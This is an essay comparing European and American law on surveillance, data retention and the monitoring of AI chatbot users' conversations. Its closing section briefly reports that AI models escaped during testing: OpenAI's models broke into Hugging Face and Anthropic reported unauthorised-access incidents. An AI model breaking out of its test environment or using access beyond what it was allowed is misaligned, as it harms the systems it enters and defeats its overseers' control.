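In 2008, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court considered a law that let the domestic intelligence service of North Rhine-Westphalia secretly break into people's computers. Because a computer can hold extensive information about a person's life, the judges recognised a separate right to the confidentiality and integrity of information technology systems. They allowed covert access only where facts indicate a concrete danger to an exceptionally important interest, and in principle only with a judge's prior approval.

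In its 2016 ruling on the Federal Criminal Police Act, the Court extended this reasoning to a set of covert powers against international terrorism. It accepted the powers in principle but found that many of the rules went too far. It also held that most of the deeply intrusive covert measures require a "sufficiently identifiable danger". Specific facts must show what type of incident may occur and that it will occur within a foreseeable time, though the authorities don't have to know exactly how events will unfold. The facts must also identify the people involved well enough for officers to aim the surveillance mostly at them. Assumptions based on general experience do not meet this standard.

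The Federal Constitutional Court's *Automated data analysis* (2023) applied the rule to software. In 2017, the state of Hesse bought a system from the American company Palantir that linked separate police databases and could also draw on telephone traffic data and the contents of seized mobile phones. By the time of the hearing, 2,099 people had access to it, and police used it in around 14,000 cases a year. About 12,000 of these were precautionary analyses, run to prevent certain serious crimes without police having to show that a danger had already arisen. Hamburg had passed a law similar to Hesse's but never used it.

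The judges found that analysing data the police already hold lawfully may be a further interference, sometimes a graver one than the original collection, because software can combine scattered records into a profile that no officer could have assembled by hand. A simple search for a known name intrudes little. The analysis is more intrusive if the software looks for statistical oddities without a starting suspicion, scores how dangerous individuals are, or learns new criteria by itself. It is less intrusive if the system deals with non-matches within seconds and nothing further happens to the people concerned.

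The judgment then matches severity to justification:

- A serious interference requires both a particularly weighty interest, such as life, liberty or the security of the state, and at least an identifiable danger to it.
- A less serious interference requires only one of the two. The authorities may act on an identifiable danger to an interest of considerable weight, or protect a particularly weighty interest on a thinner factual basis.
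- If the software reveals nothing that officers could not realistically have found by hand, only more slowly, it may be enough that they keep to the purposes for which the data may be used. Even then they need some grounds for the analysis.

The provisions in Hesse and Hamburg allowed serious interferences as a precaution, before any identifiable danger, and the Federal Constitutional Court held them unconstitutional. It declared Hamburg's void but let Hesse use its own until the end of September 2023 at the latest, under strict conditions that included written reasons in each case. Under the ruling, legislators can either keep a powerful tool and reserve it for identifiable dangers, or allow earlier use and restrict the data and methods in the law itself.

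The German and EU scales diverge most when a threat is grave but general. Under the EU ruling of 2020, a serious threat to national security could justify storing data about the whole population, while the German dragnet ruling required more specific facts about a terrorist threat before police could search students' records. This may be partly because storage by a telephone company intrudes less than a police search for suspects. But a court would probably need to choose between the two approaches if the only evidence of danger were that an AI model had become capable of causing it.

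### Plans and proposals in 2025 and 2026

Since the directive was annulled, the EU has had no common law on data retention for criminal investigations, though the Commission has been working towards one. *Towards new EU data retention rules* (González Vidal and Mildebrath, 2026) reports that the Commission planned to finish an impact assessment in the first quarter of 2026 and suggested that a proposal might follow by the end of June. In July the assessment was still unpublished, and reservations from at least one influential member state had made a proposal less certain. No proposal appears to have followed by early December.

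According to a Council of the EU paper from November 2025, most governments wanted any new law to stay within the limits set by the Court of Justice, but some wanted to reassess necessity and proportionality because technology and crime had changed. In a survey that year, the 15 governments that replied considered targeted retention insufficient. They preferred to vary the storage period by type of data and to control access strictly. The Meijers Committee, a group of legal experts, objects to the similar idea of targeting access instead of retention. It argues that safeguards on access cannot compensate for missing limits on what companies store, and the Court's case law supports this argument.

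Germany's government has taken up the option that the 2024 ruling allowed, with a bill that would make internet providers store IP addresses for three months. Experts disagreed sharply about the bill at a parliamentary hearing in October, according to the Bundestag's *Sachverständige uneins bei geplanter IP-Adressspeicherung* (2026). Parliament was still considering it on 16 November, when the Pirate Party, which campaigns on digital rights, published *Quick Freeze statt Generalverdacht* (2026), urging members to reject it.

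A pending EU case could change the scale much more. Belgium's Constitutional Court has asked the Court of Justice (CJEU) whether Belgium's 2022 data retention law is valid. The law covers fraud, malicious use of networks and breaches of network security. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar gave a non-binding opinion on 3 September 2026. According to the CJEU's *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026), he would extend the reasoning about IP addresses to all traffic and location data. States could then order general retention for aims less serious than national security, provided that watertight separation prevented anyone from drawing precise conclusions about private life.

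Szpunar nevertheless considers the Belgian law disproportionate. It covers a very broad set of data without requiring real separation, and in some circumstances it lets companies decide what to store and extend the storage period. This discretion could matter to AI providers, which currently set many of their own storage rules.

### Has the scale loosened?

Critics see a steady retreat in the Court of Justice's rulings on data retention. The Court rejected blanket retention in 2014 and 2016, allowed it for national security in 2020, and in 2024 allowed it for IP addresses even to combat minor offences. Juszczak and Sason, who analysed the rulings up to 2021, had already observed that the Court reconfirmed its case law while leaving wide room for exceptions. La Quadrature du Net, which lost the 2024 case, called the ruling a "major U-turn" in *Surveillance and Hadopi* (2024) and said it authorised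 mass access for "petty purposes". The group also suspected that governments had been rewarded for ignoring earlier judgments for years.

The Court attached conditions to each exception that the states' own laws had often lacked. General retention for national security requires a proven threat, a time limit and binding review. General retention of IP addresses for ordinary crime requires technical separation. The Court also did not always give way. In its 2022 rulings, it refused to extend the national security exception to murder.

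This reply is mostly convincing for the 2020 exception but less so for the 2024 ruling, which added a technical condition but also let the authority obtain names without prior approval in the early stages. A better defence is that the scale stayed the same. If separation prevents anyone from building a profile, the intrusion is milder, and a lesser aim can justify it. The dispute is then about whether separation works. Mildebrath and González Vidal cite the legal scholar M. Rojszczak, who argues that the judges underestimated how easily authorities can combine data and draw inferences. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, maintains that the ruling on IP addresses cannot justify wider retention of traffic and location data. If the Court follows Szpunar's opinion, it will overturn that view.

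Conditions also depend on who enforces them. French authorities have affirmed a threat to national security continuously since 1994, and general retention has continued on that basis. France's highest administrative court and its Court of Cassation accepted this, although the exception was supposed to be temporary. France also appears to let investigators use quick freeze orders to reach data that companies stored for national security, which the 2022 rulings prohibited. The German threshold is harder to stretch because a government has to find new facts for each identifiable danger, whereas it can renew a general warning every year.

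## What does the United States Constitution require instead?

The United States has no general proportionality test for surveillance. The Fourth Amendment to its Constitution forbids "unreasonable searches and seizures", so American judges first ask whether the government has searched anything, a question that matters much less in Europe. If it hasn't, the amendment doesn't apply, however excessive or useless the measure is. A search must be reasonable, which in a criminal investigation generally means that the police need a warrant. A magistrate may issue one only on probable cause (a fair probability that the search will turn up evidence of a crime), and it must describe what the police may search.

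### A reasonable search need not be the least intrusive one

When a search serves a need other than ordinary police work, courts may drop the warrant requirement and weigh the interests directly. In Vernonia School District v. Acton (1995), an Oregon school district tested the urine of randomly chosen student athletes for drugs. The Supreme Court considered how much privacy the athletes could expect, how deeply the tests intruded, how serious the drug problem was and how well the tests addressed it. These factors resemble suitability and balancing, but not necessity. The family that sued argued that the school could instead test only students it suspected of using drugs. The Court replied that it had repeatedly refused to say that only the least intrusive practicable search can be reasonable, and it upheld the tests.

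City of Ontario v. Quon (2010) is closer to monitoring messages. A California police department read transcripts of texts from an officer's work pager to find out whether the monthly limit on texts was too low or he was using the pager for private matters. An appeals court found this unreasonable because less intrusive methods existed, such as warning the officer first or letting him black out his private texts. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the ruling, noting that judges looking back at a search can nearly always imagine an alternative. On this reasoning, a law that made AI providers store prompts (step 4) would not fail merely because analysis under the customer's own encryption keys (step 3) worked equally well.

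Milder alternatives matter under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. When a law restricts speech because of its content, courts apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to have a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it. In 2000 the Supreme Court struck down a law that in practice confined sexual cable channels to late-night hours, because operators could have blocked the channels for any household that asked. Most AI monitoring would probably escape strict scrutiny, because it does not forbid anyone to type a question. In Laird v. Tatum (1972), the Court held that people could not sue merely because army surveillance of political activity deterred them from speaking; they had to show a more specific harm.

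The Court applies an intermediate standard when a state forces people to disclose their associations. Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta (2021) concerned California's demand that tens of thousands of charities name their major donors. The Court required narrow tailoring, though not the least restrictive means. The demand still failed, because the state collected the names in bulk and seldom used them. A requirement to send the state everyone's prompts could face a similar objection, at least where the prompts revealed political ties.

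### Are chat logs private?

The modern definition of a search comes from Katz v. United States (1967), in which federal agents had recorded a man's calls from a public telephone booth. The government conducts a search when it intrudes on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. In the 1970s the Court made a large exception, the third-party doctrine. It held that bank customers had no reasonable expectation of privacy in cheques and deposit slips that bank employees handled (United States v. Miller, 1976), and that telephone subscribers had none in the numbers they dialled (Smith v. Maryland, 1979), because they had voluntarily given the information to a company and accepted the risk that it would reach the government. Taken literally, the doctrine would leave every prompt unprotected, because the AI provider receives it.

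Courts have since narrowed the doctrine for digital records. In United States v. Warshak (2010), a federal appeals court extended Fourth Amendment protection to emails stored with a provider. In Carpenter v. United States (2018), the Supreme Court held that the police conduct a search when they obtain seven days of records showing which cell towers a suspect's phone connected to. *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025) explains that lower courts have drawn three factors from that judgment: how revealing the data are, how broad and comprehensive they are, and whether their collection is inescapable and automatic.

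The latest ruling in this line is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). In 2019 a man robbed a Virginia credit union of $195,000. The police had no suspect, so they obtained a geofence warrant requiring Google to hand over location data for phones within 150 metres of the building around the time of the robbery. Google first supplied anonymous data on 19 users, then two hours of movements for nine of them, and finally three names, including Okello Chatrie's. The government argued that this was not a search, because two hours of data reveal little and because Chatrie had chosen to switch on Google's location log.

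Six of the nine justices held that it was a search. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for five of them that the amendment applies however much or little information the police obtain. She reasoned that nearly everything on a smartphone requires the user to opt in to something, so people don't give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do". The Court left the appeals court to decide whether the warrant was valid. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson would have gone further, because the officers themselves chose whose movements and names to obtain, without returning to the magistrate. Her objection resembles the European requirement to assess necessity and proportionality at each stage of bulk interception.

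Kagan compared the location log to emails, documents and photographs, which people regard as their own even though a company stores them. Saved chats seem to belong on that list, and they can reveal a person's thoughts as well as their movements. But a court could treat them differently, because a user sends each prompt to the provider's own system to get an answer. In 2025 Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google searches. The lawyer William Fallon cites the ruling to show how aggressively some courts still apply the third-party doctrine. But it came before *Chatrie* and does not bind courts elsewhere.

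The provider's own monitoring could also weaken the user's claim. The judges in Warshak suggested that an expectation of privacy might become unreasonable if a provider announced that it would audit, inspect and monitor its customers' emails, and AI providers announce something similar. In February, PYMNTS's *Federal Judge Rules AI Chatbot Conversations Can Be Seized as Evidence* (2026) reported that a judge in Manhattan had refused to treat a defendant's chatbot conversations like conversations with a lawyer. One reason, according to Woods Rogers' *Your AI Chatbot Just Became a Federal Witness*, was that Anthropic's privacy policy let the company use and disclose what the defendant, Heppner, had typed. The case concerned attorney-client privilege, which has its own strict rules on confidentiality. If courts applied the same reasoning to the Fourth Amendment, closer monitoring by the provider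 would leave users with less protection against the police. Under European law, by contrast, a deeper intrusion requires stronger safeguards.

In May 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* found no federal ruling on whether users have a reasonable expectation of privacy in their chatbot histories. None appears to have followed.

Investigators have sometimes obtained warrants anyway. In 2025, federal agents in a child exploitation case knew that an unidentified suspect had asked ChatGPT what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. They obtained a warrant ordering OpenAI to identify the user from that prompt and others. In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, Pfefferkorn (2026) reads the warrant application as a sign that the government thinks the Stored Communications Act covers AI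 companies, though she acknowledges that the agent may have copied the wording from a template. She argues that the statute requires a warrant for prompts and outputs even if the Constitution doesn't.

On 3 December 2026 a federal judge in California found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. According to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), she ordered the release, with narrow redactions, of chats by an 18-year-old who had killed eight people in British Columbia. The dispute concerned sealing documents in a civil lawsuit, not police access. But if other judges agree with her about the Act, users will depend on the Fourth Amendment and on company promises, such as OpenAI's policy of demanding a warrant or its equivalent before giving content to the police.

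### A duty to report and a duty to search

The Fourth Amendment restrains the government, so it does not apply when a private company searches its customers' messages for its own reasons and tells the police what it found. This private search doctrine covers much of today's AI monitoring. TechSpot reports that OpenAI's staff can review conversations its software flags, and may contact the police if they see an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. The company made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*).

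The Fourth Amendment does apply if the company acts as an agent of the government. Congress avoided this problem in section 2258A of title 18 of the U.S. Code, which requires providers to report child sexual abuse material but not to search for it. In United States v. Rosenow (2022), a federal appeals court explained that "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching", because providers may choose not to search their users' data at all.

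Strong official encouragement can turn a private search into a government one. In Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association (1989), the Supreme Court applied the Fourth Amendment to drug tests that federal rules permitted railways to carry out but didn't require. It upheld the warrantless tests because they were meant to prevent accidents, not to prosecute employees.

The extent of the private search also matters, because without a warrant the police may repeat that search but not go beyond it. In United States v. Wilson (2021), Google's software had matched four email attachments to known abuse images, but nobody at Google had opened them. The appeals court that later decided Rosenow held that an officer needed a warrant to look at them. Another appeals court had reached the opposite result in a similar case the year before. If the Wilson rule applied to AI, police would need a warrant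 to read a chat when no reviewer had checked the alert. They might not need one if a reviewer had already read the chat (step 5).

### Bank records as a model for AI

A company that must report only what it finds may decide not to look, so another option is to make companies keep records. The main precedent is California Bankers Association v. Shultz (1974), in which the Supreme Court upheld the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. The Act required banks to record their customers' identities and transactions and to report transactions above set amounts. In de Mello Barreto's account, three features mattered: the government could not see the records without legal process, the rules covered specific kinds of transaction, and the records had a clear connection to law enforcement. Two of the six justices in the majority warned that a large extension of the reporting duties would raise difficult constitutional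 questions, because people's finances reveal much about their activities and beliefs.

From these laws de Mello Barreto develops a proposal for AI. Providers would report misuse and keep certain records, but only to prevent catastrophes such as biological attacks or the hacking of critical infrastructure. (Several states have since passed laws on reporting AI safety incidents.) The proposal suggests further safeguards:

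- Software would scan only for indicators of catastrophic risk that the rules define in advance.
- Providers could not send unflagged conversations to the state in bulk.
- They would delete the data after a fixed period unless a warrant preserved them.
- Police could not use the data to pursue lesser harms.
- Independent boards would review the system, and users could sue over improper access.

The argument for such a law is that companies already monitor users and decide for themselves when to help the authorities. Without clear limits, they may give the government more than it is entitled to.

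De Mello Barreto also tests the idea against *Carpenter*. Chats score high on the first factor because they can expose intimate thoughts directly, and their score on the second is rising as more people use AI. The third was the weakest in 2025, since people type prompts deliberately. *Chatrie* has largely removed that weakness. By the government's own estimate, only about a third of Google's account holders had switched on the location log, and the Court still refused to treat them as having given up their privacy. The ruling may even unsettle the law on bank records. NACDL, the American association of criminal defence lawyers, advises its members that these are among the records lawyers could now try to protect.

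This strengthens the case for requiring a warrant when the police want to read stored chats, but it does not necessarily rule out storage. Carpenter and Chatrie were about police obtaining data. Under Shultz, a bank does not search anyone on the government's behalf merely by keeping records the law requires. A narrow record-keeping duty could therefore be constitutional if the police needed a warrant to read the records.

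The scanning in the proposal is harder to defend. If the law orders companies to scan, it mandates searches, which Congress carefully avoided doing in the reporting statute. The government would have to argue, as in Skinner, that the searches prevent disasters and are not ordinary police work. That argument is weaker if the results go straight to prosecutors. In Ferguson v. City of Charleston (2001), the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument for a public hospital that tested pregnant patients for cocaine and passed positive results to the police.

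Keeping the records narrow may also be difficult. A bank can tell from the amount whether it has to report a transaction, while an AI provider has to examine a prompt to know whether it is dangerous. Some attacks become visible only across many exchanges. This creates pressure to store everything, and de Mello Barreto considers blanket monitoring constitutionally suspect.

A duty to keep records would also prevent a company from protecting users in the simplest way, which is to have nothing to hand over. Google received 982 geofence warrants in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. In July 2025 it moved location logs onto users' devices, and it told the U.S. Supreme Court that it can no longer answer such warrants. Pfefferkorn thinks AI companies can learn from Google's example.

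### The same rule under both tests

Suppose a law required providers of models above a capability threshold to store every exchange for 30 days, scan them for signs of biological or cyber misuse, have staff review flagged exchanges, and report confirmed misuse. No court has ruled on such a law, so the table gives likely results inferred from case law.

| Question | European courts | American courts |
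|---|---|---|
| May the law require storage of everyone's exchanges? | Storage is an interference in itself and needs a grave enough threat and strict limits | Storage may not count as a search until the government seeks access |
| May it require automated scanning? | Possibly, for a grave threat, with specific and reliable criteria and a person to recheck each hit | The scan is probably a government search and needs a warrant or an exception |
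| What if a milder method works as well? | The law fails the necessity test | The law can still be reasonable, unless strict scrutiny applies |
| When may police read one user's stored chats? | With prior approval from a court or independent body, for a sufficiently serious aim | With a warrant based on probable cause, if *Chatrie* extends to chats |

The results differ most on storage. A European court could strike down the law on that ground, especially if the government could show only that the models had become more capable and not that anyone was planning an attack. An American court might accept the storage but object to the scanning. American law could be the stricter of the two on scanning, because the European Court of Human Rights has let an intelligence agency search the messages of people it did not suspect, while an American government would have to bring a similar search within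 an exception to the warrant rule. The Fourth Amendment would not restrain a provider that carried out the storage and scanning without a law or strong official pressure behind it.

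## Does the test bind a private AI company, and can a state order it to monitor its users?

European human rights law, like the Fourth Amendment, mainly restrains governments. Article 8(2) of the Convention limits interference "by a public authority", but Anthropic and OpenAI are private companies that monitor their users under contract. A user who objected to 30-day storage could not sue either company at the European Court of Human Rights, which hears cases only against states.

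The proportionality test can still affect what these companies do. States have a duty to protect people's privacy from other private parties, so a national court may have to weigh a company's reasons for monitoring against the user's interests. EU data protection law applies to companies directly and includes a necessity test. If a state orders a company to monitor its users, the state must justify the order under the full test.

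### What the Court has told employers

The European Court of Human Rights has worked out how the duty to protect applies to monitoring mainly through workplace disputes. In Bărbulescu v. Romania (2017), a private company had asked a sales engineer to open a Yahoo Messenger account to answer customers. It recorded his messages for about a week, showed him a 45-page transcript that included intimate exchanges with his fiancée, and dismissed him for breaking its ban on private use. The Romanian courts upheld the dismissal. The Grand Chamber found a violation because those courts had not established whether the company warned him that it might read his messages, what specific reason it had for monitoring him, or whether a less intrusive method would have worked.

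The Court gave national judges six factors to consider. It wrote them for employers, so adapting them to an AI provider, as the right-hand column does, is an inference.

| Factor in *Bărbulescu* | Equivalent question for an AI provider |
|---|---|
| Notice | Did users know beforehand that the provider could store and read their exchanges? |
| Extent and intrusion | Does the monitoring cover all exchanges or some, and do people read them or only software? |
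| Legitimate reasons | What danger does the provider want to prevent, and does that danger justify looking at content? |
| Less intrusive methods | Could the provider detect the same misuse while seeing less? |
| Consequences | Does a flag lead to a warning, a closed account or a report to the police? |
| Safeguards | Who can open a stored exchange, and how can a user challenge the result? |

Notice is important but not always decisive. In López Ribalda v. Spain (2019), a supermarket manager found more than €20,000 of goods missing in a single month. He told the staff about some new cameras but not about the hidden ones aimed at the checkouts, and dismissed several employees after ten days of filming. The Grand Chamber found no violation, holding that a reasonable suspicion of serious misconduct, together with large losses, could justify secrecy, but that the slightest suspicion could not.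 An AI provider that secretly monitored every customer would find little support in this judgment, because the supermarket had a concrete suspicion and filmed a small area for a short time.

The most recent case, *Guyvan v. Ukraine* (2025), involved data about calls, not their content. An employee could use his work phone for private calls if he paid for them, and his employer could obtain billing records to work out who owed what. In 2015 the company requested 13 months of roaming records for a different purpose, to check whether he had been abroad on days when the attendance register listed him as at work. The records also listed the numbers he had been in contact with, which the company did not need. Ukrainian courts at three levels rejected his complaint because they did not regard the records as his personal data.

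The European Court of Human Rights held that a private company's conduct could not count as an "interference" by the state, but that very similar principles apply when a state fails to protect someone. National courts must carry out the proportionality analysis, and the Ukrainian courts had not. The judges unanimously found a violation without deciding whether the employer had acted lawfully. If national courts apply this reasoning to AI, a provider that stored prompts to detect cyberattacks could not assume that it may reuse them for an unrelated purpose, even if storing them was originally justified.

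These judgments apply most directly when a business monitors its own staff. An employee whose flagged prompts go to the employer's security team should therefore have notice and access to a court. A consumer's position is less certain, because people can leave an AI service more easily than a job but may also confide more in it than in an office messaging account. The Court gives states considerable freedom in how they protect privacy between private parties, so it would probably require them to provide a proper hearing but not to set any particular limit on monitoring.

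The duty to protect can also support closer monitoring. In K.U. v. Finland (2008), someone posted a false dating advertisement in the name of a 12-year-old boy, and Finnish law gave the police no way to make the internet provider identify the poster. The Court found that Finland had failed to protect the child. A victim of AI-assisted abuse might cite this judgment to argue that a provider must be able to identify the user responsible, which would favour step 6 (verified identity). But the case concerned identifying one person after a known offence, and it does not establish a duty to store everyone's messages in advance.

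### Necessity in data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to companies that offer services to people in the EU, wherever the companies are based. Under its data minimisation rule, they may process only the personal data they need for a stated purpose. They must delete or anonymise the data once they no longer need it for that purpose. The GDPR protects anyone whose personal data appears in a prompt, including a patient whose doctor pastes in a medical history.

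Every use of personal data needs a legal basis. For safety monitoring, a company will often rely on its "legitimate interests", which involves a three-part test: the interest must be legitimate, the processing must be necessary for it, and the rights of the people concerned must not override it. In Meta Platforms v. Bundeskartellamt (2023), the Court of Justice of the EU explained that processing is necessary only if the company could not reasonably achieve its aim just as effectively by less restrictive means. This requirement is close to the necessity test for states, and it binds an AI provider even when no government has asked it to monitor anyone. If a competitor showed that it could detect the same misuse without storing readable prompts, a data protection authority could ask why the provider still stored them.

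The same judgment limits which aims a company can choose. The Court accepted network security as a legitimate interest, but held that a social network cannot in principle rely on its legitimate interests to collect data to help the police, because fighting crime is unrelated to its business. It would need a legal obligation to do that. Preventing customers from using a model to write malware seems close enough to an AI provider's business to count as a legitimate interest, but building an archive of chats in case investigators want them later probably does not.

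The GDPR also prohibits processing sensitive data, such as data about health, religion or sexual orientation, unless a specific exception applies, and a company's legitimate interests are not among the exceptions. In Meta Platforms, the Court held that the prohibition covers a whole set of data collected together if the company cannot separate out the sensitive items. People often write to AI models about their illnesses and beliefs. A provider could ask users for explicit consent, but a patient described in a doctor's prompt has not given any. The provider could also rely on a law that allows such processing for reasons of substantial public interest, but that law would have to be proportionate.

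An AI provider usually handles a business customer's data on the customer's behalf and may use the data only as instructed. If the provider then keeps the data for its own safety checks, it arguably becomes responsible for that use and needs its own legal basis. The customer must also have a lawful way to pass the data on. These requirements may partly explain why the regulated firms resist 30-day storage.

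### When a state gives the order

When a state makes companies monitor their users, the state itself interferes with those users' rights, as the data retention cases show. Article 8 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which took over the rule from an older directive on electronic commerce, also forbids outright any general obligation on online intermediaries to monitor the information they transmit or store, or to search actively for signs of illegal activity.

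SABAM, a Belgian society that collects royalties for composers and other authors, brought the leading cases. It asked a court to make the internet provider Scarlet filter all its customers' traffic for pirated music, indefinitely and at Scarlet's expense. In Scarlet Extended (2011), the Court of Justice held that EU law prohibited such an order. The filter would have examined every customer's communications, might have blocked lawful files, and would have required Scarlet to maintain a complicated, expensive system permanently. In SABAM v. Netlog (2012), the Court applied the same reasoning to a social network.

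The prohibition allows some orders to look for specific content. In Glawischnig-Piesczek v. Facebook Ireland (2019), the Court allowed judges to order a platform to remove posts identical or equivalent to one they had already found illegal, as long as the platform did not have to assess the content independently.

In Poland v. Parliament and Council (2022), the Court reviewed an EU copyright directive that required large sharing platforms to make their best efforts to keep protected works off their sites. The directive did not mention filters, but the Court accepted that platforms receiving huge numbers of uploads had no practical alternative, and it attributed the resulting limit on free expression to the EU legislature. It still upheld the rule because of the directive's safeguards. Rights holders had to identify the works, platforms did not have to judge whether doubtful uploads were lawful,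 and users could complain. The Court added that a filter that could not adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful content would be incompatible with freedom of expression.

If these rulings applied to AI services, a state could more easily order a provider to look for known abuse images than for conversations that suggest an interest in biological weapons. Software can check images against a list of known ones. But a question about how a virus spreads could come from a student, a vaccine researcher or an attacker, so the provider would have to make the kind of independent judgment that the Court does not allow monitoring orders to require.

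Governments can also act without passing a law. In M.M. v. the Netherlands (2003), police suggested that a woman record her telephone calls with a lawyer she accused of sexual offences, and helped her set up the equipment. The Strasbourg court treated the recording as an interference by the state. American courts take a similar view of private searches that officials strongly encourage. The same reasoning could apply to an AI provider that monitors certain users because an agency has asked it to.

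### The dispute over private messages

The EU has spent years arguing about whether to make companies scan private messages for child sexual abuse material. Its ePrivacy Directive protects the confidentiality of communications, but a temporary 2021 law made an exception that let messaging services scan voluntarily. In 2022 the Commission proposed a permanent law that would also allow compulsory "detection orders".

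The European Parliament agreed to such orders in 2023, but only if a court issued them and they targeted users already known for such offences, according to Agence Europe's *Political negotiations between EU Council and European Parliament*. The governments in the Council of the EU didn't agree on a position until November 2025, and it contained no compulsory orders. Magnus Brunner, the commissioner responsible, told members of the Parliament that he was disappointed. Negotiations on the permanent law began that December. The fourth round, in May 2026, concentrated on general provisions and on removing, blocking and delisting material, according to the Council of the EU's *Outcome of the trilogue on 11 May 2026 and next steps* (2026).

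Parliament voted by 311 to 228 in March 2026 against extending the temporary law (eucrim, *CSAM Regulation*), and the law expired in early April. The extension came back in July at a later stage of the procedure, when rejecting it required an absolute majority of 360 (European Parliament, *Combating child sexual abuse*, 2026). Only 314 members opposed it and 276 supported it, according to *EU Parliament greenlights Chat Control 1.0* (2026) by the campaigner and former MEP Patrick Breyer. Parliament instead adopted an amendment to exclude end-to-end encrypted messages. It had earlier insisted on judicial review, but it now accepted that court authorisation would be hard to impose, according to Telecompaper's *European Parliament wants encrypted comms excluded in new ePrivacy derogation proposal*.

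The Council approved the renewal later that month, and Telecompaper's *EU reinstates ePrivacy derogation to allow online checks* reports that it lasts until 8 April 2028. At that stage the Council can adopt a law only by accepting all of Parliament's amendments, so the exclusion for encrypted messages presumably applies. Voluntary scanning is legal again, but compulsory scanning is still only a proposal, and the governments have rejected it.

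Supporters of scanning argue that children cannot report most of this abuse themselves and that investigators depend on the companies' alerts. Opponents object that it searches everybody's messages without suspicion. The Court of Justice has not ruled on either version. In Schrems (2015), it held that giving the authorities general access to the content of communications compromises the essence of the right to private life, and the Strasbourg court later ruled similarly in *Podchasov*. A system that sends the authorities only suspected matches reveals much less, so a court might weigh its benefits and harms instead of rejecting it outright.

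Scanning that the law calls "voluntary" may also be a response to legal pressure. The Council's version treats scanning as one way for a service to reduce the risks it poses, and critics quoted in Digital Watch's *EU states strike deal on chat-scanning law* fear that platforms will scan more to protect themselves from liability. AI law could have the same effect. If a government punishes a provider whenever somebody misuses its model, the provider has a strong reason to read users' prompts, even if the government never orders it to.

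### Do these rules cover AI chats?

It is uncertain whether the ban on general monitoring protects users of a service such as ChatGPT or Claude. The ban covers services that transmit or store information provided by their users. An AI provider stores chat histories and uploaded files, which is an argument for treating it as a hosting service. But users mainly want the model's answers, which the provider's own system generates, and the storage may be incidental. A court could reasonably apply the ban to the saved history but not to the generation of answers.

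The ePrivacy rules on messaging fit chatbots less well, because they protect exchanges between a limited number of people and most chatbot conversations involve only one person. A chatbot in a group chat on a messaging app would be a harder case. If the ePrivacy rules do not apply, an AI provider can scan prompts without relying on the temporary law, and its users depend on the GDPR for protection.

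Even if neither set of rules applied, a legislature would still need to justify a monitoring order. The GDPR requires any law that obliges companies to process personal data to be proportionate to its aim. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, on which the Court also relied in Scarlet Extended, binds EU institutions, and national governments when they implement EU law. The ban on general monitoring is ordinary legislation, so the EU could create an exception for AI, but that exception would still have to comply with the Charter.

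### The developer's own rights

A monitoring order also limits the company's freedom to conduct a business, which the Charter protects, but the Court of Justice allows legislators to restrict that freedom for many reasons. A wealthy AI developer would struggle to defeat an order on cost alone. The cost argument worked in Scarlet Extended partly because the users' rights also counted against the order.

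However, developers can't always represent their users' interests. A company that fears a fine for weak safeguards may want to store more user data than it needs, and one that wants to keep its detection methods secret may refuse to tell a user why it closed an account. In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (2025), a case about an automated credit check, the Court of Justice held that a company cannot use trade secrets to withhold an explanation altogether. The company must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's. A user who lost an important account through a fully automated decision could try to rely on that ruling.

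The EU's AI Act imposes its strictest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes when training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Their developers must evaluate the models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Act does not expressly require them to monitor users. But the accompanying Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, gives monitoring and filtering inputs and outputs as an example safety measure.

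Following *Poland v. Parliament and Council*, if a developer could not reduce a risk sufficiently without scanning every exchange, a court might attribute the scanning to the Act and examine it as a measure of the EU legislature. The developer could reply to a regulator, or a user to the developer, that other measures are available, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests or limiting who may use it. As more capable models make those measures less adequate, a general duty to reduce risk comes closer to an order to monitor.

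The Act requires the measures in the Code to be proportionate to the risks. According to Mougan and colleagues, the Code's safety chapter refers to both proportionality and precaution and makes more extensive evaluations depend on the results of "lighter-touch" ones. This wording helps a developer whose model poses little risk, but it helps users less, because it mainly concerns how the developer's effort compares with the danger and does not specify how much loss of privacy a given danger can justify.

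Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, require safeguards, and restrict a model or remove it from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act builds some proportionality into these powers. For example, the AI Office may evaluate a model to check compliance only if the information it has requested proves insufficient, and it must keep trade secrets confidential. The powers concern documents and models, and they do not expressly let officials browse customers' conversations.

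In October, the Commission's executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen said that the AI Office had sent requests for information on security, external evaluation and "monitoring how models are used" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). A developer could easily read such a request as a sign of what the regulator expects, even though it is not an order to watch users more closely.

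### The planned investigations and the research exemption

The first major dispute over these powers concerns models that escaped during testing. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic reported its three incidents of unauthorised access. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing to investigate both companies formally, possibly starting that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It has not found that either company broke the law.

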